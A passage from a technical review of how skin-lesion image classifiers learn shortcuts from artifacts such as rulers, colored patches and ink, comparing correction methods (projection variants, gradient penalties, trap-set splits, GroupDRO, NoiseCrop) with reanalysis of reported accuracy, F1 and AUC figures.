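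Average precision measures how well the ranking places labeled images near the top. At each labeled image in the list, it takes the share of images up to that point that have a label, then averages those shares. In two convolutional networks, directions scored 0.98 to 1.00 for patches and 0.85 to 0.93 for rulers. The best single neuron scored at most 0.90 for patches and 0.70 for rulers, so directions work better for this task.

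The ruler result may hold only for some kinds of ruler. The ruler labels that Rane and colleagues used cover only about 8 percent of the rulers that Wegley and colleagues counted. With labels that incomplete, a direction that ranked all rulers equally high would have an average precision near 0.08. If the labels in this test were similarly incomplete, an average precision of 0.85 or more means that the direction responds mainly to the kind of ruler that was labeled. Both the correction and the test with pasted rulers could then miss other kinds. That would be a serious gap, because the six scale bars affected the Heidelberg product so differently.

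The searches also turned up features that are debatable as artifacts. Some of the neurons that stood out for melanoma in a ResNet50 responded to rulers, and others to a bluish tint. Pahde and colleagues list the tint among the artifacts. But *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) counts a blue-white veil over the lesion among the valid signs of melanoma, and a neuron that responds to blue could be detecting it. Penalizing that neuron could reduce sensitivity. As Pahde and colleagues point out, unusual behavior can be clinically valid, so a dermatologist needs to judge each feature before anyone corrects it.

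The network also did not link rulers to a single class. The same ruler neurons stood out for both melanoma and benign keratosis, and ruler neurons stood out for nevi too. In a different network that only separated melanoma from everything else, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* found that the scale-bar neuron was slightly more important for melanoma, while blue patches and red skin counted strongly toward "other".

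### Correcting for an inserted circle

For skin lesions, the extension tests corrections only on the networks trained with a black circle in some melanoma images, and does not repeat the correction of real ink, patches and rulers. Two of the methods are new here. The latent penalty works like RRR but penalizes the gradient along the artifact direction. Reactive projection applies P-ClArC only to images that meet a condition, such as containing the artifact. The third network is a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that processes an image as a grid of tiles. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses on clean images and on the same images with the circle.

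| Correction | VGG16, clean / circle | ResNet50, clean / circle | ViT, clean / circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 25 | 87 / 28 | 81 / 27 |
| RRR, exact masks | 82 / 73 | 84 / 51 | 77 / 59 |
| RRR, masks from the direction | 81 / 73 | 87 / 43 | – |
| Latent penalty | 82 / 64 | 86 / 76 | 81 / 31 |
| Projection | 42 / 58 | 82 / 59 | 81 / 30 |
| Reactive projection | 84 / 59 | 87 / 60 | 81 / 30 |

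RRR worked best in VGG16 and the ViT, while the latent penalty worked best in ResNet50. A hospital would therefore need to test the methods on its own network before choosing one.

In VGG16, the masks derived from the direction worked as well as exact ones. They covered only the circle's edge, so their overlap with its true area was at most 0.14, but penalizing the edge was enough because that was the part the network used. In ResNet50, where the overlap was similar, the exact masks did better by 8 points.

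The internal measure was again misleading for the ViT. The latent penalty reduced the network's sensitivity along the artifact direction from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy with the circle rose only from 27 to 31 percent. The direction presumably missed most of what the network used to recognize the circle.

Correcting for the circle recovered much more of the loss than correcting for real artifacts did. RRR regained 48 of the 60 points that VGG16 had lost to the circle, but only a third of the loss from pasted patches in the 2023 comparison. This may be partly because a circle around the edge covers less of the lesion. The circle was also a far stronger shortcut than the real artifacts, so the methods may rank differently on real artifacts.

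The extension reports that, without the inserted circle, VGG16 misdiagnosed 9 percent of non-melanoma lesions as melanoma, ResNet50 3 percent and the ViT 5 percent. These false-positive rates are for uncorrected networks and don't count missed melanomas. Pahde and colleagues give false-positive rates after correction only for an experiment with heart recordings.

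## What projection costs on clean images, and two attempts to lower the cost

P-ClArC, the projection Anders and colleagues proposed, changes the activations of every image, even though most contain no artifact. Bareeva and colleagues measured how this affects the diagnosis of artifact-free images. They trained three networks on ISIC 2019, estimated directions for colored patches, skin-marker ink and bright reflections, and projected all three out of the activations after the last convolutional layer.

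| Network | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, projected | F1, uncorrected | F1, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 79.4 | 21.5 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 73.2 | 30.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 82.0 | 8.5 |

F1 fell much further than accuracy, as it would if the networks still recognized the most common diagnosis but lost most of the others.

### A network that probably called every lesion a nevus

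Suppose a network labels every image a nevus, and a share *q* of the images really are nevi. Its accuracy is then *q*. For nevi, its sensitivity is 1 and its precision is *q*, and for the other seven diagnoses F1 is zero. The macro F1 is therefore

macro F1 = (1/8) × 2*q* / (1 + *q*)

With *q* = 0.515, the nevus F1 is 68.0 percent and the macro F1 is 8.5 percent. The projected EfficientNet-B0 has exactly these scores, so it probably classified every lesion as a nevus and missed every melanoma.

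This is an inference, because Bareeva and colleagues report neither the share of nevi in their test set nor how they averaged F1. The share is plausible, since nevi make up 51 percent of ISIC 2019. The averaging can be checked against another experiment in the paper, in which networks had to distinguish two kinds of computer-generated bird. The clean test set appears to contain 67 images of one kind and 100 of the other. After projection, ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 40.1 percent and an F1 of 28.6, and VGG16 had 59.9 and 37.5. The accuracies equal 67/167 and 100/167, and the F1 scores match macro averaging if each network put every bird in one class.

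The projected EfficientNet-B0 also probably diagnosed very few melanomas correctly, if any. If it had caught 1 percent of them with no false alarms, its macro F1 would have been about 8.7. The same network scored 51.7 percent with an F1 of 8.5 when every test image had a reflection pasted into it, which is again consistent with calling every image a nevus.

The other two networks could still recognize some lesions that weren't nevi. If they still classified every nevus correctly, ResNet-18 diagnosed about 20 percent of the remaining lesions correctly and VGG16 about 25 percent. Before the projection, those shares were at least 66 percent for ResNet-18 and at least 58 percent for VGG16.

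### Why clean images changed so much

Clean images vary along the reflection direction, so projecting it out changes them too. Bareeva and colleagues also found that the artifact directions in ResNet-18 were not perpendicular to the average feature directions of the diagnoses, so removing an artifact also removed some of what separates the diagnoses. The overlap was very large in a second bird experiment, which had ten classes and used ten background objects as artifacts. In EfficientNet-B0, the cosine between an artifact direction and a class direction reached 0.90, and projecting out all ten artifacts lowered clean accuracy from 86.6 to 10.7 percent.

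Besides overlap, the choice of reference images probably explains why EfficientNet-B0 predicted nevus. Projection sets each image's value along a direction to the average of those reference images. If nevi average 1 and melanomas average 3, a reference set of nevi moves every melanoma to 1. Bareeva and colleagues estimated each direction from clean images of the diagnoses that the artifact accompanies, which are nevi and benign keratoses. If the reference average came from similar images, projection gave every melanoma the typical value of a benign lesion.

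Dreyer and colleagues inserted an artificial artifact into melanoma images only, estimated the artifact's direction from melanoma images with and without it, and projected that direction out. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images fell from 84.2 to 19.7 percent. This is close to the share of melanomas in ISIC 2019, 18 percent, so the network may have called most lesions melanoma. Depending on the reference images, projection could therefore make a classifier miss nearly all cancers or flag nearly all lesions.

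Removing several directions together can do more damage than removing each one separately. With *V* as the matrix that has one artifact direction per column, the joint projection is

*h*(*a*) = *a* − *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ(*a* − *z*)

Projecting out several artifact directions together finds the point closest to *a* that has the reference value along every one of them. Suppose the directions are *v*₁ = (1, 0) and *v*₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the evidence for melanoma lies along (0.5, −0.87). The evidence has cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 with the two directions, so projecting out either one alone removes a quarter of it. Projecting out both removes all of it, because the evidence is *v*₁ − *v*₂. Two directions are a much smaller part of a layer with hundreds of neurons, but if the evidence lies partly in their plane, projecting out both can still remove more of it than the separate cosines suggest.

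### Projecting only when a condition is met

Bareeva and colleagues' remedy is reactive class artifact compensation (R-ClArC), which applies the projection only to images that seem to need it. The network first classifies the image as usual. A rule then produces a set *r*(*x*) of artifacts to remove from image *x*:

- If *r*(*x*) is empty, the original diagnosis stands.
- Otherwise, the program projects out the directions of those artifacts and recomputes the later layers.

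They tested three rules for selecting artifacts. The class rule selects the artifacts that accompanied the first diagnosis in the training images. It selects patches and ink for a nevus, and ink and reflections for a benign keratosis. The artifact rule selects any artifact that a linear classifier detects in the activations. The combined rule selects an artifact only if both of the other rules do.

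Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images, then the accuracy and F1 on test images with a pasted reflection.

| Projection applied to | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images | 83.3 / 50.1 / 50.2 | 79.5 / 20.1 / 17.7 | 85.3 / 57.9 / 57.1 |
| All images | 61.0 / 45.1 / 14.4 | 63.8 / 56.8 / 24.3 | 51.5 / 51.7 / 8.5 |
| Images that meet the class rule | 83.3 / 59.5 / 52.4 | 78.2 / 47.7 / 32.1 | 78.6 / 65.7 / 53.0 |
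| Images that meet the artifact rule | 83.0 / 46.2 / 43.8 | 79.2 / 27.6 / 15.4 | 83.5 / 59.8 / 45.1 |
| Images that meet both | 83.0 / 50.3 / 50.2 | 79.2 / 27.4 / 20.8 | 84.4 / 63.0 / 56.3 |

Accuracy on clean images stayed within 2 points of the original in eight of the nine tests of conditional projection. Results were similar in the 2025 experiments by Pahde and colleagues with an inserted black circle, where conditional projection lowered it by at most 1 point.

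The exception was EfficientNet-B0 with the class rule, which lost 6.7 points of accuracy. Its F1 on clean images fell from 82.0 to 71.6. Summed over the eight diagnoses, that is a loss of about 83 points, roughly as much as if the network had stopped recognizing one diagnosis. That diagnosis is probably benign keratosis, which makes up 10 percent of the images and is always altered by the class rule. If the network classified most keratoses as nevi, the error would matter less than a missed cancer, since both are benign.

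The results with pasted reflections are weaker than they look from accuracy alone. VGG16 had its highest accuracy when the projection was applied to all images, rising from 20.1 to 56.8 percent, but labeling every image a nevus would have given about 52 percent. The class rule gave VGG16 a better F1. In EfficientNet-B0, all three rules raised accuracy and lowered F1, so the gains were probably mostly among nevi. ResNet-18 scored 3.9 points lower with the artifact rule than with no correction, although Bareeva and colleagues write that R-ClArC consistently beat the uncorrected networks.

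The test also favored the corrections, because Bareeva and colleagues estimated the reflection direction from images with pasted reflections like those in the test.

### Which rules protect melanomas

The class rule never changes the network's initial diagnosis of melanoma, because none of the three artifacts accompanies melanoma in the ISIC 2019 data. The combined rule doesn't either, so neither rule can lower melanoma sensitivity below that of the uncorrected network. They can harm melanoma detection only by adding false alarms, when they change a benign diagnosis to melanoma.

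The artifact rule has no such safeguard. It alters every image in which the detector flags an artifact, including correctly diagnosed melanomas, and can cause the classifier to label them as nevi. For a clinic, this difference matters more than the small differences between the rules in accuracy on clean images.

However, the class rule also leaves false melanoma alarms uncorrected. In the Heidelberg experiment, ink beside harmless moles made the network flag them as melanoma, and a class rule based on ISIC 2019 would not correct those errors. Linking ink to melanoma as well would let the program correct them, but it would also remove the protection for correctly diagnosed melanomas with ink beside them.

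Bareeva and colleagues also tested images with real artifacts. There were apparently only 56, since every accuracy they report for this set is a multiple of 1/56. ResNet-18 diagnosed 45 correctly before correction and 45 or 46 afterwards, depending on the rule. VGG16 diagnosed 44 correctly before and 44 to 47 afterwards, while EfficientNet-B0 fell from 47 to 33 or 34.

With the artifact rule, EfficientNet-B0 had an accuracy of 60.7 percent and an F1 of 18.9 on these images, the same as when the projection was applied to all images. A network that classified all 56 lesions as nevi would get these scores if 34 were nevi and the other 22 were split among three other diagnoses. So the rule probably preserved accuracy on clean images only because it left them unchanged, while the projection did as much harm as before on the images it did change. Many of the 22 were probably benign keratoses, since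 ink and reflections accompany that diagnosis. Any melanoma among the 22 would have been missed.

### When the detector errs

The projection damages a clean image if the detector reports an artifact that isn't there, and the classifier can still use an artifact as a shortcut if the detector misses it.

The detectors classified 91.8 to 100 percent of held-out images correctly, depending on the network and artifact. However, the data had up to five clean images for each one with an artifact, so a detector that never found an artifact could still score 83 percent. The EfficientNet-B0 detector for reflections, which was 91.8 percent accurate, could have missed about half of the images with reflections.

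The problem appears in VGG16 with the pasted reflections, even though its detector had been right on 93.4 percent of held-out images. Projecting every image reduced the share of attribution on the reflection from 46.3 to 21.1 percent, whereas the artifact rule reduced it only to 38.6 percent. Accuracy was 56.8 percent when every image was projected and 27.6 percent under the artifact rule. The detector probably missed many of the reflections, but removing only the detected artifacts, instead of all three, may also have weakened the correction. Bareeva and colleagues attribute the difference to inaccurate conditions.

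They suggest several other triggers, such as the artifact's contribution to the prediction or an expert's decision after looking at the heatmap. An expert would rarely miss a colored patch. But someone who notices a patch while the patient is still in the room could remove it and take another picture.

Even a perfect trigger would leave two problems that Bareeva and colleagues point out. Projecting an image that contains an artifact can still remove evidence about the lesion, and one direction may not capture the whole artifact.

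### Penalizing the response to the direction

Dreyer and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2023. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations as they are and retrains the later layers to stop responding to the artifact direction. Pahde and colleagues' latent penalty in the 2025 circle experiments was a method of this kind. The loss is

loss = prediction error + λ × (∇ₐ[*m* · *f*(*a*)] · *v*)²

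Here *f*(*a*) contains the network's scores for the eight diagnoses, before it converts them to probabilities, and *m* gives each score a weight. The gradient ∇ₐ shows how the weighted sum of scores changes with each activation. Its product with *v* is the rate of change along the artifact direction. Training reduces this rate while also minimizing the ordinary prediction error, to preserve the network's ability to diagnose.

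The weights *m* matter because an artifact can raise one score and lower another. Suppose a step along *v* raises the nevus score by 2 and lowers the melanoma score by 2. If both weights are 1, the changes cancel and the penalty is zero, even though the difference between the scores has changed by 4. Dreyer and colleagues therefore set each weight to 1 or −1 at random for every image. The penalty is then 4² = 16 when the two signs differ and 0 when they agree. The average is 8, which equals 2² + 2², so over many images the penalty reflects the change in every score.

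Researchers can also penalize the response for one diagnosis only. On everyday photographs, Dreyer and colleagues stopped a network from using a timestamp to identify a type of fish, without harming its recognition of digital clocks and similar objects. P-ClArC can't do this, because it changes the activations before the network computes any of the scores. For skin lesions, a single-diagnosis penalty could be useful when a feature is an artifact for that diagnosis but a valid sign of another.

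RR-ClArC needs a list of affected images but no masks. It also trains quickly, because the gradient only has to go back to the layer that contains *v*. On ISIC 2019, one pass through the training data with VGG-16 took 113 seconds, compared with 110 for ordinary training and 219 for RRR, which penalizes pixel gradients. With EfficientNet-B0, RR-ClArC took 108 seconds, ordinary training 105 and RRR 1,383.

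As with A-ClArC, the later layers can learn to rely on other evidence. But the penalty, like RRR's, can miss the effect of large changes.

### Results on a hidden pixel pattern

For the ISIC test, Dreyer and colleagues used the same hidden message as in their test of projection, not rulers, patches or ink. They wrote it into the last three bits of the pixel values for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 and the last two for EfficientNet-B0. Changing three bits alters a pixel value by at most 7 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the pattern is almost invisible, though it covers the whole image. They inserted it into 8 percent of the melanoma images (12.5 percent for ResNet-18) and later into every image of a second test set. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images and on the same images with the pattern.

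| Correction | VGG-16, clean / pattern | ResNet-18, clean / pattern | EfficientNet-B0, clean / pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 / 34.9 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 84.2 / 62.9 |
| RRR | 76.7 / 42.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 83.1 / 68.7 |
| P-ClArC | 75.1 / 49.0 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 |
| A-ClArC | 75.2 / 49.5 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 77.7 / 72.8 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3 / 57.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy with the pattern present in all three networks, recovering between 54 and 60 percent of the accuracy they had lost to the pattern. It beat the next best method by 7.5, 6.2 and 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 1 point for each accuracy. RRR was at a disadvantage here because its mask had to cover the whole image, so it also penalized attention to the lesion.

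An invisible pattern allows a cleaner experiment than a pasted ruler because it can't cover a tumor. But its invisibility also makes the results weak evidence about real artifacts. A ruler is a solid object with edges, in one part of the picture, and the network recognizes it by different features. The direction of a real artifact is also harder to estimate.

The correction reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.9 points in VGG-16, 3.3 in ResNet-18 and 5.5 in EfficientNet-B0. Given these losses and the gains on images containing the pattern, RR-ClArC would increase the number of correct diagnoses only if such images made up more than about 8 percent of a clinic's total for VGG-16, 19 percent for ResNet-18 and 30 percent for EfficientNet-B0. In ISIC 2019, ink appears in 2.5 percent of images and rulers in 13.6 percent.

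Dreyer and colleagues don't report how many melanomas the networks missed. If all the additional errors on clean images were missed melanomas, sensitivity would have fallen by about 11 points in VGG-16 and 31 in EfficientNet-B0. This assumption is pessimistic, but the networks had learned the pattern as a sign of melanoma, so reducing the response to it could also lower the scores of real melanomas whose features overlap with it.

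The penalty reduced the average response along the direction by 97 to 99 percent in the three networks, as intended, yet more than 40 percent of the lost accuracy did not come back. This is probably partly because the direction was only approximate, so some of the shift that the pattern caused lay outside it. Raising λ doesn't help with that part. In Dreyer and colleagues' tests, stronger penalties raised accuracy on images with the artifact up to a point, after which accuracy fell again.

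### Why projecting out patches alone did so little

Joint projection badly hurt the classifier on ISIC 2019. But *Reveal to Revise* projected out only the patch direction, and accuracy changed little on images with or without a pasted patch.

The number of directions removed differs, and the example with *v*₁ and *v*₂ shows how removing three could do more damage than removing one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Dreyer and colleagues removed only one direction, clean accuracy fell by 21 points for ResNet-18 and by more than 64 for EfficientNet-B0.

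The choice of layer probably contributed to the difference. *Reveal to Revise* tried several layers for each network and kept the one that did best on validation images, which would tend to rule out harmful layers. The other two experiments applied the projection at the last convolutional layer of every network. *Reveal to Revise* used an earlier layer for ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, but it also used the last convolutional layer for VGG-16, so the difference for that network must have another cause.

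That cause may be the choice of direction. *Reveal to Revise* used the weights of a linear classifier, while the two later experiments used the difference in means. Bareeva and colleagues compared classifier weights estimated from the dataset's own images with the shift caused by a pasted patch. The average cosine between them was 0.24 in VGG16, 0.16 in ResNet-18 and 0.08 in EfficientNet-B0. At those values, projection removes at most 3 percent of the shift's length, so the small benefit is unsurprising.

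The harm is also small because such a classifier favors directions along which the images within each group vary little, as Pahde and colleagues point out in *Navigating Neural Space*. In the earlier example with two correlated neurons, patch-free images have a standard deviation of 1 along the true patch direction but only 0.47 along the classifier's, so projecting out the classifier's direction moves a typical clean image less than half as far as projecting out the true one would. Projecting out the more accurate direction removes more of the patch, but also more of the variation among clean images, which may include evidence about the lesion.

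The experiments may also differ in fine-tuning. *Reveal to Revise* describes ten epochs of it for all the methods, and if the projection was active during that time, the last layers could have adjusted to it. The three experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each cause contributed to the effect. Testing both kinds of direction on the same layer of the same network, with one artifact and then three, would separate most of these causes.

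### Separating the artifact from other features

A 2025 method tries to make the direction itself less harmful. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, estimate the directions of many features together and add a penalty when they are not perpendicular:

loss = estimation error + α × ‖*CCᵀ* − *I*‖²

Each row of *C* is one feature's direction. If the directions have length 1, *CCᵀ* contains the cosines between all pairs. The identity matrix *I* has zeros for every pair of different features. The number α sets how strongly the method favors perpendicular directions over accurate ones, and researchers can give extra weight to the pairs that overlap most.

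Erogullari and colleagues ran the test on photographs of celebrities. They put a timestamp on 40 percent of the pictures of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others, often added a white box to the timestamped pictures, and trained a VGG16 to recognize blond hair. Projecting out the ordinary timestamp direction slightly improved accuracy on timestamped pictures but significantly reduced it on clean ones. With the adjusted direction, the network did well on both.

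This worked with labels for 42 features, including the timestamp and the box. A skin-lesion version would need labels for the medical features that an artifact direction might overlap with, such as pale areas or a blue-white veil. Making only the patch, ink and reflection directions perpendicular to one another might achieve nothing, because the joint projection removes the same information if the new directions span the same space as the old ones.

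Erogullari and colleagues also check how well the adjusted directions separate images with a feature from images without it. A direction can separate them well without closely matching the true one, as in Pahde and colleagues' timestamp experiment. For a skin-lesion network, a more direct test would be to compare the adjusted direction with the shift caused by pasting in an artifact, and to count the melanomas that the network still detects on clean images.

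## Training and testing with the artifact correlation reversed

In an ordinary test set, artifacts appear with the same diagnoses as in the training set, so a correction that stops a network from relying on rulers can lower its score without making it worse at diagnosing lesions. Trap sets reverse the correlation between training and testing, so that relying on artifacts lowers the score.

With an ordinary split into training and test images, a network can improve its score by using much besides the lesion. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained and tested networks on images in which a black box hid the lesion and at least 70 percent of the picture. The AUC was still 0.71, compared with 0.86 for complete images. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* repeated the test after replacing everything outside the lesion with the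 average of the training images. With the black box, the AUC fell to 0.60. Without the box, it was about 0.82, so erasing the background lowered the AUC by 0.05 even when the whole lesion was visible. Some of that drop may reflect the loss of real evidence, since the surrounding skin can help with a diagnosis.

### Building a trap set

For their 2020 paper, Alceu Bissoto, Eduardo Valle and Sandra Avila labeled 2,594 images from ISIC's 2018 challenge by hand for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. None had more than a modest correlation with malignancy. Without changing any image or diagnosis, an optimization program then divided the images so that the correlations were stronger in the training set and reversed in the test set. As Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) explain in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias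 Issues*, the goal is, for example, to put most malignant lesions with dark corners in the training set and most benign ones with dark corners in the test set.

*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) counted the artifacts in one of the five published trap sets. These are the figures for rulers. The counts without rulers are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

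| | Benign | Malignant | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, ruler | 446 | 295 | 40% |
| Training, no ruler | 1,013 | 68 | 6% |
| Test, ruler | 529 | 13 | 2% |
| Test, no ruler | 89 | 141 | 61% |

Suppose a program looks only for rulers and gives every image with one a higher score. If *m* is the share of malignant images with a ruler and *b* the share of benign ones, and ties count as half, then

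AUC = ½ × (1 + *m* − *b*)

A classifier that used only the presence of a ruler would have an AUC of ½ × (1 + 0.81 − 0.31) = 0.75 on the training images and ½ × (1 + 0.08 − 0.86) = 0.11 on the test images. An AUC near 0.5 on a trap set therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network is guessing. It may recognize many melanomas from the lesion but lose the benefit because it also uses the ruler.

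The program could not reverse every correlation. Patches remained associated with benign lesions because the whole collection has only two malignant images with patches. In this trap set, patches appear in 8 percent of the benign and 1 percent of the malignant training images, and in 12 percent of the benign and none of the malignant test images. A network that treats patches as a sign of a benign lesion therefore still does better on the test images, which makes trap sets a poor test of the corrections for patches.

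Some artifacts are also more common in one half than in the other. Ink appears in about 7 percent of the training images and 42 percent of the test images. This difference may cause some of the drop in a network's score.

### Learning Not to Learn and erasing the background

Bissoto, Valle and Avila tried to correct the networks with Learning Not to Learn (LNTL), which Kim and colleagues had published in 2019. The early layers of the network feed a classifier for the diagnosis and seven small classifiers, one for each artifact. After 100 epochs of ordinary training, the artifact classifiers join in for another 100. They learn to detect the artifacts from the early layers' output, but training reverses the sign of the gradient they pass back to those layers and multiplies it by 0.3:

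gradient for the early layers = ∇(diagnosis error) − 0.3 × ∇(artifact error)

Training thus adjusts the early layers so that their output helps with the diagnosis but makes the artifacts harder to detect.

The comparison also included networks trained and tested on images with the background erased. All the networks below learned from trap training sets. The values are AUCs averaged over five splits. The last two columns come from the teaching atlas, which has both dermoscopic images and ordinary close-up photographs.

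| Network | Correction | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, close-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | None | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inception-v4 | Background erased | 0.558 | 0.724 | – |
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet-18 | Background erased | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| ResNet-18 | LNTL | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| ResNet-152 | LNTL | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

The uncorrected Inception-v4 fell from 0.863 on an ordinary split to 0.526 on the trap test. On the dermoscopic atlas, it scored 0.835 after ordinary training and 0.785 after training on a trap set. The drop on the atlas is much smaller, so the network had learned a good deal about lesions despite the strengthened correlations.

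Bissoto, Valle and Avila conclude that LNTL helped only on the close-up photographs. They appear to base this on comparing ResNet-152 with the uncorrected Inception-v4, but these are different networks, and they report no uncorrected ResNet-152. They give results both with and without LNTL only for ResNet-18, where LNTL raised the score by 0.067 on the trap test, 0.038 on the dermoscopic atlas and 0.024 on the close-ups. This is better than the paper's summary suggests, though the resulting trap-test score of 0.514 is still poor. Results did not improve when they trained on the larger ISIC 2019 set, attached the artifact classifiers to later layers or made those classifiers deeper.

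### From pixels to features

Hair, gel bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion, so erasing the background doesn't remove them. Bissoto, Valle and Avila therefore argue that researchers should separate artifacts from the diagnosis in the network's features (its internal activations) instead of in the pixels.

Their results only partly support this. Erasing the background raised ResNet-18's trap score by 0.177, far more than LNTL did. On the atlas, however, erasing the background lowered the AUC of both networks, while LNTL raised it for ResNet-18. The atlas is the better guide to clinical performance, because a trap test exaggerates the benefit of removing anything that correlates with an artifact.

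Artifact features may also be hard to separate from lesion features. When the researchers ranked images by feature similarity, the network grouped pictures that contained an oval outline, whether it came from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. Suppressing such a feature would remove information about the lesion's border along with the artifact.

### Training on the worst group

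In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) moved to ISIC 2019 and trained ResNet-50 networks to separate melanoma from benign lesions, leaving out basal and squamous cell carcinomas. They grouped the 12,360 training images into "environments" by diagnosis and by which of the seven artifacts each image contains. For example, one environment might hold melanomas with a ruler and dark corners, and another might hold benign lesions with only hair. More than 90 of the 256 possible combinations occur in the training set.

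Instead of the average loss over all images, group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

loss = max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

Suppose 1,000 melanomas with rulers have an average loss of 0.1 and 10 melanomas without rulers have an average loss of 2. The average over all 1,010 is 0.12, and ordinary training can lower it only slightly by improving on the ten. GroupDRO instead minimizes the highest group loss, which here is 2. The model can lower that loss by learning to use evidence that works without the ruler, or by memorizing the ten images. To limit memorization, the method stops training early and penalizes large weights more heavily.

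Nobody had labeled the artifacts in ISIC 2019 by hand at the time, so the 2022 study inferred them with classifiers trained on the 2018 labels. These classifiers may be unreliable on images from other clinics. In the 2020 experiments, such classifiers detected rulers with an AUC of 0.98 on ISIC images but only 0.70 on the atlas. The ink and dark-corner masks that Wegley and colleagues checked by eye would allow a more accurate version of the experiment.

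### An adjustable level of bias

The 2022 trap sets have a bias level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that an image goes to the set assigned by the optimization program rather than to a random one. The correlation between rulers and melanoma changes as follows.

| Bias level | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.34 |

Patches again accompany benign lesions on both sides at every level.

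The study also changes the test images, but not the training images, with a procedure called NoiseCrop. NoiseCrop uses a mask to locate the lesion, replaces everything else with random colored noise, and enlarges the lesion to fill the frame. Unlike the cropping in the Heidelberg ink experiment, it also removes the skin close to the lesion and any information about the lesion's size.

At the highest bias level, Bissoto and colleagues report these AUCs on the trap test:

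| Training | Original test images | NoiseCrop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 | just over 0.72 |
| GroupDRO | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Representation self-challenging reached only 0.59 on the original images. It suppresses the network's most predictive features during training and needs no artifact labels.

NoiseCrop alone produced nearly all of the gain, and GroupDRO added at most 0.02. An ordinary network trained with strong artifact correlations had evidently learned useful lesion features and used them once the background was gone. *Even Small Correlation* later reached the same conclusion using colored squares artificially inserted into images.

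An AUC of 0.74 is still low. If the scores for melanomas and for benign lesions follow bell curves of equal width, a network set to catch 90 percent of melanomas would also flag about 64 percent of benign lesions, compared with 84 percent at an AUC of 0.58. The study reports neither sensitivity nor specificity.

GroupDRO might have done better with other settings. The researchers chose its settings using validation images drawn from the training set, where artifacts still help predict the diagnosis. When they chose the settings with knowledge of the test data, the AUC reached 0.77, but a clinic would not have that knowledge.

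### The price when the bias is weak

At low bias levels, GroupDRO scored below ordinary training, and NoiseCrop also lowered scores. The study plots these losses but does not give their size. The closest published figure comes from Bissoto, Valle and Avila, who erased the background in both training and testing and found that Inception-v4 lost 0.05 on an ordinary split.

Bissoto and colleagues suggest that NoiseCrop may only appear to harm performance. At level 0 the artifacts correlate with the diagnosis in nearly the same way in training and testing, so a network that ignores them loses an advantage it wouldn't have on data with different correlations. But removing real diagnostic evidence would cause the same drop, and a random split can't distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a clinic whose photographs resemble the archive's would see a real loss in performance, because the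 artifacts there would still help predict the diagnosis.

However, a clinic can't dismiss an artifact just because its correlation with the diagnosis is small. *Even Small Correlation* put a colored square at the edge of every image in HAM10000 and varied how often the square's color matched the diagnosis, from 52 to 80 percent of the time (50 percent would be uninformative). Networks learned to use the color even at low levels of bias.

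### Results on outside collections

The 2022 study also tested the networks on four sets from collections that supplied no training images. It presents the AUCs only as curves, and its text describes their direction:

- PH2 (200 dermoscopic images): GroupDRO improved the results at every bias level.
- The teaching atlas, under the name Derm7pt (872 dermoscopic images): GroupDRO brought no gain.
- The atlas's close-up photographs (839 images): GroupDRO helped only after training with strong bias.
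- PAD-UFES-20 (531 smartphone photographs): GroupDRO combined with NoiseCrop did consistently better than ordinary training.

NoiseCrop had brought most of the gain on the trap test, but adding it made the results worse on the first three of the four outside sets.

Bissoto and colleagues attribute the pattern to the artifacts in each collection. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink, both of which appeared in training, while the atlas has a different style of ruler and few dark corners. They conclude that the networks learned to ignore known artifacts without relying more on medical features. This explanation fits the GroupDRO results on PH2 but fits PAD-UFES-20 less well, because the improvement there came with NoiseCrop, which erases familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds alike.

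NoiseCrop's failures may have other explanations. The background may contain other, unlabeled shortcuts, which would make the other networks' scores too optimistic. Healthy skin may also contain useful evidence, and the noise itself may confuse the network. The 2022 paper considers this last explanation unlikely because NoiseCrop worked well on ISIC 2019, but a later paper from the same group proposes it as a reason for NoiseCrop's weaker results.

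### Selecting features with a few clicks

In that later paper, *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (2023), Bissoto, Barata and colleagues correct the features of each test image while leaving both the pixels and the weights alone. A person clicks on points in the lesion and points on the artifacts. For each channel *c* of the last feature layer, the program adds up the activations at the lesion points, *P*, and at the artifact points, *N*:

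*S*(*c*) = α*P*(*c*) − (1 − α)*N*(*c*)

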